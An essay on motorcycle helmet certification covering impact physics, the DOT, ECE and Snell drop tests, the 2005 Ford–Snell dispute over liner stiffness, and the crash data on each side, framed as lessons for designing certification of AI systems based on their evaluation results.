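# What helmet certification disputes teach about designing AI safety standards

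## How a helmet protects the head and how it is certified

A crash helmet is a stiff shell with a crushable foam liner, designed to reduce injury when the wearer's head hits something. Buyers can't see how well a helmet will protect them, and measuring its protection destroys it, so they rely on certification, a formal statement by the maker or another body that the helmet meets a written standard. The main test in these standards is an impact test, in which a laboratory drops the helmet with an artificial head inside and measures how abruptly the head stops. Laboratories have certified helmets this way since the late 1950s, and engineers, doctors, makers and riders have argued ever since over whether a helmet that passes will prevent injury. People who design safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to study these arguments because they also hope to issue certificates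 based on test results.

### Stopping the head over a longer distance

When a helmeted head hits the road, the part of the shell that touches the road stops almost at once. The head keeps moving and crushes the foam liner against the stopped shell, and the foam slows the head by pushing back. The Snell Foundation, a Californian non-profit that writes helmet standards and tests helmets against them, describes a crash this way in its *Technical Response* (2005). The foam, usually expanded polystyrene, gives the brain about 5 to 6 milliseconds to slow down, according to the foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The shell spreads a concentrated blow over a larger area of foam.

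The benefit is easy to calculate. A head that falls from height *h* arrives with a speed *v* given by *v*² = 2*gh*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. If a constant force then stops it over a distance *d*, the deceleration *a* satisfies *v*² = 2*ad*. Put the two together and

*a*/*g* = *h*/*d*.

The deceleration in multiples of gravity is the drop height divided by the crush distance. A 3 m drop with 30 mm of crush gives 3,000/30, or 100 g. If the head had only 3 mm to stop in, the same drop would give 1,000 g. The head's mass doesn't affect this ratio, but it matters when an engineer chooses the foam, because a heavier head needs more force for the same deceleration.

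*Prevention of Traumatic Brain Injury with Liquid Shock Absorption* (2019) explains that, for a given impact energy and padding thickness, a constant force yields the lowest peak acceleration. If the force varies during the stop, it must at some moment exceed its average, and that moment sets the peak. Helmet engineers call the highest acceleration in an impact "peak g".

Foam comes fairly close to the ideal, up to a point. As *Toward reducing impact induced brain injury* (Moss, King and Blackman, 2012) describes, foam is briefly springy, then its cell walls buckle and it crushes under a constant load until its cavities have collapsed completely. After that, the force climbs steeply. Engineers call this complete collapse densification, or "bottoming out", and it creates the central trade-off in helmet design.

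Two idealised liners each have 30 mm of usable crush. As they crush, the softer one decelerates the head at a constant 100 g and the stiffer one at 200 g.

| Drop height | Softer liner | Stiffer liner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 100 g, 15 mm of crush | 200 g, 7.5 mm of crush |
| 3 m | 100 g, all 30 mm of crush | 200 g, 15 mm of crush |
| 4 m | 100 g for 30 mm, then bottoms out | 200 g, 20 mm of crush |

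In drops of up to 3 m, the softer liner slows the head half as abruptly as the stiffer one. In a 4 m drop, it has absorbed only three quarters of the energy by the time it is fully crushed, and the head hits the hardened foam at about 4.4 m/s. The Snell Foundation has seen readings in its laboratory jump "well beyond 500 and up into the thousands" at that point.

Real foams stiffen somewhat as the impact gets faster, but the pattern holds. Moss and his co-authors simulated a 5 kg cylinder striking military and football helmet pads, all scaled to a thickness of 19 mm. At 3 m/s and below, the hardest pad gave a slightly worse injury score than the two softer ones. At 4.6 m/s, the softest pad densified completely and its score became far worse than the others'. They conclude that a single foam of a given shape is roughly optimal for only one impact energy. Stacking soft foam on hard widens the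 range of energies a pad can handle well, as does making the pad thicker. Thicker pads did better at every speed they simulated.

A thicker helmet could have both a softer liner and more capacity for severe blows, but the Snell Foundation says helmets are already as thick as riders can reasonably be expected to wear, so designers must choose between the two. The foundation is a party to the long dispute over which of these a motorcycle helmet should have, and how much bulk riders will accept is partly a matter of taste. Both sides of the dispute agree on the physics behind the choice.

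The shape of the struck object also affects the braking force. A hemisphere bends the shell and loads only a small patch of liner, so the force is lower and the liner crushes deeper. A helmet can therefore give a lower reading on a rounded surface than on a flat one, even though its liner is closer to bottoming out.

### The drop test, step by step

*Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Test Procedures* (Bendig and Wietholter, 2026) reports a test series for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The series used a modified version of the impact test in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 218. NHTSA first published this standard in 1973, and it is the basis for the "DOT" label on American motorcycle helmets.

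1. The technician measures the inside of the helmet and picks a headform, an artificial metal head, to match. Headforms come in six sizes. With its carriage, the falling headform weighs between 3.1 and 6.1 kg.
2. The technician sets the helmet at a fixed height on the brow, fastens the chin strap and mounts the headform on a vertical rail above the anvil, the steel surface that the helmet will strike. One anvil is flat and the other is a hemisphere.
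3. The headform falls. It must be moving at about 6 m/s when it meets the flat anvil, equivalent to a free fall of 1.8 m, and at about 5.2 m/s when it meets the hemisphere.
4. An accelerometer at the headform's centre of gravity records the deceleration throughout the impact.
5. The technician repeats the drop on the same spot, then moves to another. Each helmet takes two blows at each of four places.
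6. The laboratory compares each recording with three limits. Peak g may not exceed 400. The total time above 200 g may not exceed 2 milliseconds, and the total time above 150 g may not exceed 4.

Under the federal standard, laboratories also test helmets after heating, chilling or soaking them. Bendig and Wietholter tested helmets only at room conditions, and used newer headforms that fit the helmets better, which may be why their peaks were generally lower than those in the regulator's compliance tests.

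All 160 impacts, on twenty helmets of four models, met the limits. The highest peak was 219 g, a little over half of the 400 g the standard permits. The longest time above 150 g was 3.2 milliseconds, much closer to the limit of 4. So the time limits constrain a helmet more than the peak limit does. A liner that held the head at a steady 220 g would take about 2.8 milliseconds to stop it from 6 m/s, and would fail the 2-millisecond rule even though its peak was 180 g below the limit.

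On the flat anvil, the second blow to a spot gave a higher peak than the first in all forty pairs, as expected from liner foam that was already partly crushed. Readings ranged from 77 to 126 g on the hemisphere and from 130 to 219 g on the flat anvil, partly because the drop onto the hemisphere was slower.

Other standards use the same method with different numbers. Under the Snell Foundation's *2025R Standard for Protective Headgear* (2024), the first blow on the flat anvil is at 8.2 m/s, which gives the same headform 87 per cent more energy than 6 m/s does. The peak limit is 275 g for all but the largest headform, and there is a third anvil, a steel edge 6.3 mm wide. The technicians also choose where to strike and with which anvil, and the foundation expects them to seek out each helmet's likely weaknesses. The maker therefore does not know in advance exactly where the blows will land.

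In all these guided drops, the headform falls straight down and hardly rotates, so the readings provide almost no information about rotation, which newer tests try to measure.

### Where the limits came from

*Predicting Cumulative and Maximum Brain Strain Measures From HybridIII Head Kinematics* notes that current helmet standards seldom explain their choice of measure, and traces their reliance on head acceleration at least partly to research from the 1950s and 1960s. The best-known of that research came from Wayne State University in Detroit.

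In 1954 the Ford Motor Company commissioned Wayne State to drop cadaver heads, and whole embalmed cadavers, onto steel blocks. Narayan Yoganandan of the Medical College of Wisconsin gave this account at the workshop summarized in *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards* (Fenner, Thomas and colleagues, 2005). When a skull fractured, the researchers recorded the size and duration of the acceleration. Experiments with air blasts to exposed brains and hammer blows to animal heads supplied more data points, according to *When Physics Meets Biology* (Young, Rule and colleagues, 2015).

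The result was the Wayne State tolerance curve, which plots the average acceleration of the head against the duration of the impact. The curve slopes downward because the longer an impact lasts, the less acceleration the head can withstand. For any duration, it marks the highest acceleration that a person should tolerate without a skull fracture. Fracture served as the sign of severe injury, and the curve does not show milder harm to the brain.

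Engineers later turned the curve into a formula, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC). To compute it, they take a stretch of the recording from time *t*₁ to time *t*₂, find the average acceleration *A* over that stretch in g, and calculate

HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *A*^2.5,

choosing the two times, in seconds, so that the answer comes out as large as possible. The exponent makes intensity count for more than duration. In the 3 m drop above, the softer liner holds 100 g for 7.8 milliseconds and scores about 780. The stiffer liner stops the head in half the time at twice the deceleration, and scores about 2,200.

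Young and colleagues trace the HIC to only 23 tests on five embalmed cadavers, though they credit it with large improvements in car safety. They also cite a risk curve, a formula that gives the probability of injury at each level of impact. On that curve, a HIC of 700 carries a 5 per cent chance of a life-threatening brain injury, and 1,400 a 50 per cent chance. American car standards use 700 as their limit. The European motorcycle helmet standard current in 2005 allowed 2,400, and Snell's 2025R standard allows 2,880. Judging the helmet limits against the risk curve or the car limit is unfair, because researchers calibrated the HIC to the head of a crash-test dummy and helmet laboratories use a rigid metal one.

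*Helmet Standards*, a web page on the research behind bicycle helmet tests, includes a 1982 account of the peak limits by George Snively, the physician behind the first Snell tests. Early studies suggested that 400 g meant almost certain permanent brain injury. Snively and the others who wrote the first standards took off 25 per cent for safety and set the limit at 300 g, where they still expected a concussion. Voigt Hodgson of Wayne State said in 1989 that he trusted the 400 g figure but was not confident that the data supported the published conclusions about duration. That same year, an official of the US Department of Transportation said that the DOT time limits came from Wayne State research. If these recollections are right, the time limits, which come closest to deciding whether a helmet passes the DOT test, rest on the part of the research that Hodgson trusted least.

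A single pass mark also rests on the assumption, which the Snell Foundation states openly, that the risk of injury stays low up to some level of impact and then rises sharply. Under this threshold model, a helmet that reduces a blow to 150 g may be no safer than one that reduces it to 250 g, provided both are below the threshold. If risk rises gradually instead, every reduction is worth having. The foundation wrote that all the crash helmet standards of 2005 relied on the threshold model, but that experts disagreed about where the threshold lay.

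To check any such number, researchers must compare it with injuries to people, which requires a common measure of harm. They usually use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal and untreatable). Doctors and crash investigators assign the grades afterwards from field data, the records of what happened to people in real crashes. Researchers can then reconstruct a crash to compare the head's acceleration with the injury's grade.

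Such work tends to produce lower figures than those in the standards. *The Head AIS 4+ Injury Thresholds for the Elderly Vulnerable Road User* cites earlier studies that matched 200 g with AIS 3 and 250 g with AIS 4. In its own reconstructions, the chance of an AIS 4 or worse head injury reached 50 per cent at about 203 g. Those victims were old, and a metal headform in a laboratory accelerates differently from a living head in the same fall, so the figures do not prove a 300 g limit wrong. They are still a good reason to doubt that it separates safe impacts from unsafe ones. The US Army based its limits for aircrew helmets on its own accident records and chose 175 g at the headband and 150 g at the crown.

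The test limits shaped helmet design. According to *D-HAT* (2025), designers originally chose the liner's thickness and stiffness empirically, to get helmets through the required tests.

### Three routes to a label

Much the same drop test can stand behind quite different labels, depending on who runs it and when.

The DOT label rests on self-certification, which means the maker declares that its own product complies and an authority may check afterwards. The federal standard covers every motorcycle helmet for use in the United States. The Scorpion EXO Covert X, one of four models Bendig and Wietholter tested, was already on sale when its straps came apart in four of five strength tests, although it met the impact limits. A recall over the strap system followed in June 2024.

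European countries use type approval, under which an authority or its appointed laboratory must approve a model before anyone may sell it. The rules are in Regulation 22 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, and riders know the label as "ECE". The Snell Foundation, a rival certifier, claims that ECE, like DOT, relies mostly on manufacturers to police themselves. That claim describes the years of production after approval better than the approval itself.

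Snell's label is voluntary and additional to whatever the law requires. A maker submits seven to nine helmets for each structural design, and the laboratory destroys all but one. If they pass, the maker signs a contract and buys serial-numbered labels. The foundation then keeps testing samples from stock meant for shops, a practice known as market sampling. If a sample fails, the next round uses slightly slower drops, 7.9 m/s instead of 8.2 m/s on the flat anvil, so that a second failure is hard to blame on measurement error. The foundation tests over 3,000 helmets a year. It has no manufacturers on its board, but they pay its fees, about $2 per motorcycle helmet, and it depends on their continuing to want the label.

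The foundation exists because a helmet failed to protect William "Pete" Snell, an amateur racing driver. He crashed his Triumph at Arcata, California, on 19 August 1956 and died of head injuries. His helmet was made of leather and pressed cardboard, and Hagin (2001) describes it as "approved" in *An Unheralded Auto Safety Pioneer*. Snively, who was there as both racer and track physician, began testing the helmets that drivers could buy, and Snell's friends supported the work with their memorial fund. Of sixteen or more models, two were far better than the rest and some were almost worthless in a violent accident. The friends set up the foundation in 1957, and it issued its first certification in 1959.

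Snell's helmet was approved, but it did not protect him. AI systems can likewise pass their tests and still cause harm. The AI counterpart of the drop test is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Evaluation-based certification means certifying an AI system because of its results on specified evaluations. This certification is useful only if systems that pass do less harm in use than they otherwise would, and test results alone cannot establish that. Helmet disputes provide nearly seventy years of laboratory results and injuries to compare, and in each dispute we can ask when passing a test means less harm.

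## Snell, DOT and ECE: the dispute over how stiff a motorcycle helmet should be

In June 2005 the American magazine *Motorcyclist* published a test of 16 helmet models by the journalist Dexter Ford. Ford argued that Snell's label, the most prestigious on the market, went to helmets that were too stiff for the crashes most riders have, and that an $80 helmet with only a DOT label would protect them better. The Snell Foundation answered that softer helmets would fail riders in the worst crashes. The two sides disagreed about which blows riders' heads receive and how much harm each kind does, not about which helmets had passed, since every helmet tested gave readings low enough for all the standards then in force.

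### Three sets of limits

The DOT standard was compulsory in the United States, and more than fifty countries accepted the European standard, then ECE 22-05. Snell's standard was M2005, which differed little from the earlier M2000. The comparison below draws on a Snell briefing, published by webBikeWorld as *Snell M2010 Motorcycle Helmet Standard*, and on Ford's article, reposted by Bikernet as *Motorcycle Helmet Performance*.

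| | DOT | ECE 22-05 | Snell M2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest blow | 6 m/s (1.8 m drop) | 7.5 m/s (2.9 m drop) | 7.75 m/s (3.1 m drop) |
| Blows on one spot | Two, equally hard | One | Two, the second with about three quarters of the energy |
| Anvils besides the flat one | Hemisphere | Kerbstone | Hemisphere and edge |
| Peak limit | 400 g | 275 g | 300 g |
| Limits involving time | 2 ms above 200 g, 4 ms above 150 g | HIC of 2,400 | None |
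| Headform | Heavier for larger helmets | Heavier for larger helmets | 5 kg for every size |

Because of the DOT time limits, Ford put that standard's effective ceiling at 250 g.

Helmet makers found one Snell test harder than all the others. The laboratory dropped the helmet with 150 joules of energy onto a steel hemisphere about the size of an orange, then dropped it on the same spot again with 110 joules. Peak acceleration could not exceed 300 g in either impact. On the same anvil, the two DOT impacts for a medium helmet total about 135 joules, roughly half of Snell's 260.

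The second blow is a major reason a Snell helmet must be so stiff. Suppose a liner has 30 mm of usable crush and pushes back on a 5 kg head with a constant force. It could absorb the first blow alone while decelerating the head at 102 g. To absorb both blows in the same 30 mm, it must decelerate the head at 177 g from the start, because foam crushed by the first blow can't absorb the second. The hemispherical anvil also requires stiffer foam, because foam firm enough to withstand a blow to one small patch is firmer than it needs to be for a flat road.

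Snell ranked the three standards differently from Ford. It estimated the hardest single blow against a hemispherical anvil that each standard guaranteed a helmet could withstand. It put ECE last, below DOT, because European laboratories hit each spot only once and use a gentler second anvil. Snell based these estimates on laboratory experience and called them approximate.

Snell also told webBikeWorld that an American standards committee chose the DOT time limits in 1968 from its experience with a test rig in which the headform swung away under the blow. Impacts on that rig lasted only two thirds to three quarters as long as in a guided drop. When the committee later abandoned the rig but kept the limits, helmets that had always passed began to fail. The committee lengthened the limits by half in 1973, but the federal government had already copied the old ones. This is a rival certifier's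 account, though it is consistent with the official recollection that the limits came from Wayne State research, since the idea could have come from that research and the numbers from the rig. If Snell is right, a calibration mistake has helped to cap the stiffness of every American helmet since, including Snell-certified ones, which must also meet the DOT limits.

### Sixteen models and a piece of Sheldon Street

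For the test, Ford hired David Thom, who had investigated motorcycle crashes at the University of Southern California in the 1970s and now ran a laboratory that did certification work for helmet companies. They asked each major brand to choose a model and send two identical medium helmets. Makers that built helmets with different shells, or to different standards, sent a pair of each. Bell, KBC, OGK, Shoei and Simpson sent nothing. Ford bought one model, the $69.95 Raider, from Pep Boys, a car-parts chain, which brought the total to 32 helmets.

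Ford and Thom did not tell the makers what the tests would be, which made it hard to prepare special samples, although a maker could still have picked its best pair. For the flat anvil, Thom set a square foot of asphalt from Sheldon Street, outside the laboratory, in concrete. Each helmet was dropped twice from about 2 m onto the asphalt, once from about 3 m (the "10-foot drop") on a fresh spot, and once from 2 m onto an upright steel edge.

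| Labels | Models | Average of the four blows | 10-foot drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT only | 3 | 152–174 g | 173–199 g |
| ECE and DOT | 4 | 161–174 g | 180–200 g |
| BSI (British) and DOT | 2 | 169–182 g | 199–215 g |
| Snell and DOT | 7 | 181–211 g | 200–243 g |

The Z1R ZRP-1, a DOT-only helmet that cost $79.95, had the lowest average, 152 g, and the Snell-certified Scorpion EXO-700 had the highest, 211 g. In the 10-foot drop, Ford contrasted the Z1R's 176 g with the Arai Tracker GT's 243 g. He called the Z1R the softest in that drop, but his chart lists 173 g for the Fulmer AFD4, another DOT-only helmet.

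Since the Snell argument was about severe blows, Ford and Thom then tried to destroy the Z1R. They dropped it from the top of the rig, at 3.9 m, once onto asphalt and once onto a curb anvil. It reached 8.5 m/s and gave readings of 209 and 208 g, and its liner was still far from fully crushed. Those drops were harder than any in the standards of the time, and they are the best evidence in the article that a soft helmet can also absorb severe blows.

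But the evidence had two gaps. Thom never used a hemisphere, the surface on which Snell says soft helmets run out of foam first. Helmets with different labels also differed in other ways. All three DOT-only models had plastic shells, while most of the others had fibreglass ones. Ford concluded that plastic shells were better in themselves, and reported that they transmitted 20 g less in the 10-foot drop than fibreglass shells from the same makers. That holds roughly for the two Scorpions in the chart, but Icon's plastic helmet transmitted 217 g and its fibreglass one 200 g. The three best performers, the Z1R, the Fulmer and the German Schuberth S-1, were also relatively large on the outside, which left room for thicker foam. So the trade-off between softness and capacity is less strict than Snell implies.

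One comparison avoids most of these problems. The Italian maker Suomy sent two versions of the same model, the Spec 1R, one built to the British standard and the other to ECE. The British version averaged 182 g and the ECE version 171 g.

### Designing for the label

In these results, the label predicted a helmet's stiffness better than its price or brand did. Ford took this as proof that the makers worked precisely enough to hit any stiffness they aimed for, and that they aimed for what the standards required. According to the article on Bikernet, the leading Snell-approved brands sold softer helmets in Europe, Japan and Britain, built to the local standards and without a Snell label. They had little choice in Europe, since Snell itself said that no helmet for a head smaller than 60 cm around could satisfy both M2005 and ECE 22-05.

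In America, customers pushed helmet makers toward Snell certification. HJC, Icon, KBC and Scorpion had entered the market with helmets that looked like those of the Japanese leaders, Arai and Shoei, but cost much less. Buyers suspected that the cheaper helmets were worse, and a Snell label was the obvious way to reassure them. Every Icon helmet was Snell certified. Phil Davy, the company's brand manager, told Ford that a designer's first five concerns in this market were all to meet the Snell standard. "You can then start designing a helmet that's safe," he said.

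James Newman, a head-injury researcher and former Snell director, called the foundation's sticker a marketing gimmick. He said a maker paid 60 cents for it and could then charge $30 to $100 more for the helmet. Davy's remark is more damaging than Newman's because it comes from someone who kept buying the stickers. It suggests that at least one maker treated certification and safety as separate jobs and did certification first. When a label influences design this much, any mistake in its test affects most of the helmets on sale.

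### The case for softer helmets

Newman wanted Snell to keep its 10-foot drop, stop hitting the same spot twice, and lower its limit on peak acceleration in yearly steps from 300 g to 250, 200 and finally 185. He argued that riders hardly ever hit their heads twice in the same place, so any foam a helmet holds in reserve for a second blow is wasted. His rough guideline from the 1980s matched 200 to 250 g with a severe head injury (AIS 4), 250 to 300 g with a critical one (AIS 5), and anything higher with death.

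Harry Hurt, who led the Los Angeles crash study that Thom worked on, wanted helmets to be "softer, softer, softer". He told Ford about riders who had lasting diffuse brain injuries even though their helmets had performed as certified. His team had reproduced those riders' crashes in the laboratory at 230 or 250 g.

Ford also argued that a small reduction in a survivable head injury can save the life of a rider who has other injuries. Doctors rate multiple injuries with the Injury Severity Score, which squares the AIS grades of the three worst injuries and adds them. A rider with a grade 4 leg injury and grade 3 injuries to the chest and head scores 16 + 9 + 9 = 34. If a softer helmet reduces the head injury to grade 2, the score falls to 29, the level at which a rider aged 45 to 64 has an even chance of living.

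The critics' largest body of evidence came from COST 327, a European research programme that collected data on 253 crashes in Finland, Germany and Britain between 1996 and 1998. *Motorcycle Safety Helmets* (Chinn, Canaple and colleagues, 2001) reports the results. For 21 of the crashes, British engineers dropped new helmets of the same kind at different speeds and angles until the damage matched that on the rider's helmet. They then compared the readings with the rider's injuries and concluded that peak acceleration should stay below 250 g. The programme estimated that better helmets could cut fatal and serious head injuries by at least 20 per cent and save 1,000 European lives a year. Ford quoted its conclusion that current designs were "too stiff and too resilient". Those designs were mostly European and softer than Snell's.

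But COST 327 gives the critics less support than Ford suggested. Half of the riders with AIS 5 or 6 head injuries had hit their heads at 57 km/h or more, about twice the speed of Snell's fastest drop. The two speeds are not directly comparable, because a head that strikes at a shallow angle puts only part of its speed into the liner. Still, the worst injuries came from very fast impacts, and COST 327 called for helmets that could absorb more energy as well as lower peak acceleration. It estimated that helmets able to absorb 30 per cent more energy would reduce half of the AIS 5 and 6 injuries to between AIS 2 and 4. It also attributed over 60 per cent of head injuries of AIS 2 or worse to rotation and only 30 per cent to straight-line motion. In computer simulations of 13 of the crashes, AIS grades did not correlate well with acceleration or HIC. On this evidence, peak g, which both sides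 of the American dispute were arguing about, was a poor guide to the severity of injuries.

### Snell's reply

Edward Becker, Snell's executive director, published a reply in September 2005. He did not question the readings, but objected that Ford had inferred fewer injuries from lower readings without evidence. Under the threshold model, a softer helmet may be no safer. The Snell Foundation also pointed out that every helmet in the test had stayed within the limits of every standard, so if some were much safer than others, DOT and ECE had to be wrong along with Snell. Becker also cited a 2003 conference of helmet and child-injury specialists, which had advised keeping the 300 g limit in children's motor sports "until more data suggest otherwise".

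Becker's second argument was that a softer liner of the same thickness absorbs less energy before it bottoms out, especially against a rounded object. Nobody thought that lower g was harmful in itself. Becker accepted that a sounder study might prove Ford right, but wrote that changing the standard would be irresponsible until there was "a clear and convincing demonstration". He had urged Ford beforehand to submit the work to a scientific journal, where reviewers could have criticised it.

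Becker was right that the test involved no injuries and could not prove that softer helmets prevent any. His point about the other standards is weaker because it assumes that risk is the same at every level below the limits, which Hurt and Newman denied. If risk rises gradually, a standard can be a sensible minimum and still leave some passing helmets safer than others.

The threshold was also less certain than the reply implied. Becker told Ford that Snively had placed it between 400 and 600 g, but Snively's 1982 account had linked 400 g with almost certain permanent brain injury. When Ford asked whether the added stiffness was hurting anyone, Becker said it was "certainly our hope" that it wasn't, and that he had no reason to think otherwise.

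The critics also questioned whether helmets need extra capacity for extreme blows. According to Ford, Hurt's team found essentially no helmeted riders who had died of head injuries alone. Those with potentially fatal head injuries had on average three other injuries that would also have killed them. Newman said that liners bottom out only in really violent crashes, when a helmet may not be able to help. If that is generally true, foam reserved for extreme blows saves few lives. But the argument rests on crashes from the 1970s and leaves out riders who survive with brain damage.

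### Flat roads and round objects

Knowing what riders' heads hit could have settled much of this dispute. The main American source was the Hurt Report, *Motorcycle Accident Cause Factors and Identification of Countermeasures* (Hurt, Ouellet and Thom, 1981). It describes more than 900 crashes in Los Angeles that Hurt's team investigated at the scene in 1976 and 1977. The team took most of the helmets apart and recorded where and how each had been struck. In 87.0 per cent of cases the worst impact was on a flat surface. In a later study in Thailand, cited by Ford, the road or its shoulder accounted for 87.4 per cent of helmet impacts.

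Becker quoted COST 327, which gave very different figures. Riders had struck "a round object" in 79 per cent of cases and a flat one in only 9 per cent. Edges such as kerbstones made up 4 per cent but were the most likely to cause an AIS 5 injury, while flat objects were the least likely to cause any injury. Ford cited the same European study for its conclusion about stiffness.

Los Angeles and Europe are unlikely to differ that much. More likely, the researchers classified objects differently. Hurt's team recorded 241 flat impacts but only 194 on pavement, so dozens were on other flat surfaces, probably mostly car bodywork. In COST 327 the motorcycle had most often hit a car. If the European researchers classed a curved door or bonnet as round, that would explain much of the gap. Becker conceded that "round object" was vague and that the curve could be a long one. A bonnet spreads the load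 almost as well as a road does, so hitting one is little guide to how a helmet performs on a hemispherical steel anvil. The kerbstone figure is also weak support for Snell, because 4 per cent of 253 crashes is about ten riders.

On repeated blows, the Hurt Report supports Newman. In 91.1 per cent of the helmets, the most damaged spot had taken a single blow. The team found no case in which a second blow of equal severity had landed in the same place as the worst one, and estimated that second blows were at most about half as hard as the first. These findings count against the DOT test even more than against Snell's, because the DOT laboratories strike twice with equal force. Hurt and his co-authors recommended the 1970 Snell sequence, which has a weaker second blow, as more realistic, though still far harsher than real crashes.

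They also judged that a single 6-foot drop was harder than about 90 per cent of the impacts their riders had suffered. They based this on the area of crushed liner. Such a drop crushes between 6 and 9 square inches, and between 84 and 94.5 per cent of the crash marks were no bigger than that. The 90 per cent figure is a share of all impacts, not weighted by injury. If the hardest tenth of impacts causes most of the deaths and disabilities, a helmet designed for the other nine tenths could still be the wrong one.

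### What the Hurt Report recorded about Snell helmets

Ford's most important claim about real crashes was that Hurt's team had found Snell helmets and DOT or equivalent helmets equally protective. The original report doesn't support this. Its chapter on helmets compares injuries with and without a helmet, and between helmets that cover more or less of the head, but not between certification labels. Hurt and colleagues also wrote that their research "could not" evaluate the peak and time limits quantitatively, because they had not reproduced all the impacts in a laboratory.

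The comments they did make about Snell were favourable. They called its label the highest qualification for protection. They observed that full-face helmets had been the most effective, that many of these met Snell's 1970 standard, and that this standard had a limit of 300 g, compared with DOT's 400 g. They rightly called any inference from this limited, because full-face helmets cover more of the head and would protect better with any label. They also noted that a few Snell-approved helmets failed the DOT test because of its "controversial" time limits, and recommended that the government accept these helmets anyway.

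Hurt and Thom may have changed their minds in the 24 years that followed, or made the comparison in later work that Ford did not identify. The 1981 data could not have supported a strong conclusion either way, because only 67 of the 364 crashed helmets were known to carry a Snell label and 62 a DOT one, and even fewer of their wearers would have had serious head injuries. The report's criticism of helmets was instead that at least 11.5 per cent of the worst impacts had landed below the area that laboratories tested.

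Nobody filled the gap for a long time. According to NTSB's *Select Risk Factors Associated with Causes of Motorcycle Crashes*, the government's next comparable source of American crash data was a study from 2016. To settle the argument, researchers would have needed many crashed helmets with known labels, matched for how hard the riders fell, and the riders' medical records. Neither side had this evidence in 2005, though each could demand it from the other.

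### M2010 and the head that weighed 5 kg

In July 2009 Snell announced a new standard, M2010, which took effect that October. It lowered the peak limit for helmets up to 59 cm from 300 to 275 g, the European figure. It also replaced the laboratory's single 5 kg headform with six weighing between 3.1 and 6.1 kg (Conner, 2009, *New World Standard?*).

Headform weight mattered most to people with small heads. Ford had reported that Snell saw no proof that large heads weigh more than small ones, and Thom, whose own study had found that they do, called the foundation out of touch with reality. A liner that decelerates a 5 kg headform at 300 g exerts a force of about 14,700 newtons. The same force would decelerate a 3.1 kg head at 484 g. That figure overstates the danger somewhat, because a lighter head crushes the foam less and may never meet its full resistance, but it shows why Ford was particularly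 worried about children. M2010 limited the force on the smallest headform to about 8,400 newtons.

Snell lowered its limit mainly so that one helmet could meet the Snell, American and European rules, Becker wrote in September 2009. Helmets built to the old limit could not enter the European market. *The New Snell M2010 Helmet Standard* (Ford, 2009) notes in its abstract that Snell had considered its critics' suggestions, but Becker's letter repeated that there were no data to show that softer helmets reduce deaths or serious injuries. In 2005 Snell had refused to lower the limit without a clear demonstration of benefit, and four years later it did so without one. It also acknowledged that, in sizes up to 59 cm, the new helmets would manage less impact energy than the old ones.

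Snell kept testing helmets with two blows, arguing that a helmet may have to protect against more than one impact because a rider can't change helmets in the middle of a crash.

### The label's money and Ford's dismissal

Becker was answering an article by Ford on the *New York Times* website. Makers could keep producing M2005 helmets until March 2012, with an outside sticker almost identical to the new one. Ford advised readers who wanted to avoid the confusion to buy a helmet without a Snell rating. He also said that helmet makers financed Snell. The foundation replied that it received no direct financial support, only fees for testing and labels, and that its directors and staff could have no financial connection with the industry.

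Both descriptions are accurate. The foundation gained little by passing any particular helmet, but it could sell labels only while buyers believed that a Snell helmet was better than the legal minimum. An argument that its standard's extra severity was useless or harmful therefore challenged its engineering and threatened its income. This financial interest doesn't make Becker's reasoning wrong, and other people had money at stake too.

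*Motorcyclist*, which depended on advertising from helmet makers, fired Ford on 7 October 2009, less than two weeks after the *Times* article. The following July, the website Hell For Leather described leaked emails between Ford and his editor, Brian Catterson, which Ford confirmed were genuine. Jalopnik reposted the article as *How The Truth About Motorcycle Helmets Got A Journalist Fired*. In an email from January 2008, Catterson wrote that a column by Ford had again cost the magazine Arai's and Shoei's advertising, worth about $100,000. In August 2009 he turned down another Snell story because the magazine had only just won Arai back. On 30 September he told Ford that the *Times* piece would probably drive both companies away again. He wrote that he knew the piece was accurate, though he thought it underplayed the improvement in M2010. He also wrote that his own job was under threat "unless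 I do something about you".

Catterson denied that advertisers had caused the dismissal. In his termination letter, he accused Ford of personal vendettas and of embarrassing the magazine at Snell's press conference, although an advertising manager had reported in August that Shoei and others found Ford's article on the event objective. Catterson told the website that no advertiser had threatened to withdraw over the *Times* piece "as they had done over the original helmet test" in 2005, and that his publishers wanted Ford gone because they saw him as a liability. Arai's advertising agent denied any involvement, direct or indirect. *A statement from Arai regarding Dexter Ford's dismissal* (Menapace) points out that Arai kept advertising on the magazine's website while Ford's 2005 article was still there.

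The emails are good evidence that Catterson feared losing advertisers over helmet stories and refused at least one for that reason. They do not show that Arai or Shoei asked for Ford's dismissal. The refusal may matter more for riders than the dismissal, because the 2005 test was one of the few public comparisons that no certifier or helmet maker had designed.

### Two helmets again

Snell's M2010 standard was supposed to make a "world helmet" possible. In 2020, Snell replaced its single set of requirements with two, M2020D for helmets sold under DOT rules and M2020R for those sold under ECE. It dropped the second blow to the same spot from M2020R, as Newman had asked fifteen years earlier, to bring the test closer to the European one, but kept it in M2020D. webBikeWorld's *The Neglected Truth About Snell M2020* gives the example of the Shoei Neotec II, which Shoei builds slightly differently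 for Paris and Dallas to pass the local test.

Ryan Kluftinger, who reviews motorcycle gear on YouTube, asked whether a label that can mean two different things means anything. The article correctly notes that a sticker behind the comfort liner identifies the version, but this helps only buyers who know to look there and what the letters stand for. The article also defends Snell helmets against the charge that they are too stiff, citing a graph from a 2009 study in which an M2005 helmet and an ECE 22-05 helmet gave almost identical readings, just under 100 g, on a flat anvil at 3.9 m/s. This is reassuring about minor falls, but the graph compares only two helmets, and the impact speed is equivalent to a drop of less than 0.8 m, whereas the differences Ford reported appeared in drops of 2 m and more. When the writer asked about Snell's claim that a blow from a hemispherical anvil would overwhelm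 an ECE helmet, the foundation offered no proof.

The 2025 standard keeps the D and R versions and adds an oblique test for rotation. Snell's director of education described the test as "nearly 30 years in the making" in MIC RideReport's *The Snell Foundation Is Revolutionizing Helmet Testing* (2025). The standard's introduction still recommends the "stiffest possible outer shell", with a liner that keeps deceleration tolerable. Snell also still declines to rank the helmets it certifies, which makes sense if everything below the threshold is equally safe.

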